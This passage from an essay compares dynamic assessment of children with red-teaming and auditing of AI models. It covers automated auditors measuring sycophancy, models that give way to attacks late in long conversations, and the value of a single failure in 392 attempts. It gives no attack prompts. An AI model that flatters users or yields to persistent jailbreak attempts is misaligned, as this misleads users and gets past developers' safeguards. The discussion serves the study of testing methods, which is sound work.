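This also makes it possible to split Vr, the remainder in the dependability formula, into chance and the tendency of particular examiners to do well with particular test-takers. The split requires the same examiner to test the same subject several times from the same starting point, which Slater and colleagues could do. For sycophancy, the effect of switching auditors differed between the two models by 2.7 points, about three times the standard error, so the difference was probably not due to chance. Grok 4.5 seems to audit DeepSeek more effectively than it audits itself.

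Testers can't always return to the same model. The researchers in the coin-flip study left out commercial models because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Companies also often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests, which would have interrupted the tests unpredictably.

Resetting the model doesn't erase what a human tester has learned, and Anthropic points out that people can't repeat an auditing challenge once they know the answer. In red-teaming, the tester learns from the session, whereas in Tom's case the person being tested does. Researchers can give separate copies of the model to people who haven't seen it before, but they soon run out of experts, which is one reason for using automated auditors. These can also start afresh, but they are imperfect substitutes for people because, as Anthropic notes, they sometimes fail in ways a person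 wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation.

The reset also prevents what Feuerstein's examiners most want to see, a change that lasts beyond the session. A model that gives way after a long conversation is unchanged when the next one begins. If its developer then trains it on the successful attacks, the result is a new model. Testers have to start again to find out whether it resists attacks in general or, like Llama, only the ones it was trained on.

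Testing twenty copies of a model is also closer to testing one child on twenty mornings, each time with no memory of the others, than to testing twenty children. Slater and colleagues ran hundreds of audits but tested only two models, so their results are precise for those two but give little information about how models in general differ. The Calgary experiment assessed many children once each, so its results are imprecise for any individual child.

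Dynamic assessment and red-teaming need different standards of success. An examiner would not conclude that a child understands analogies because he got one right in 392 tries. But when red-teaming a model that millions of people use, one failure in 392 may be the most important result, since someone who wants the prohibited answer can keep asking.
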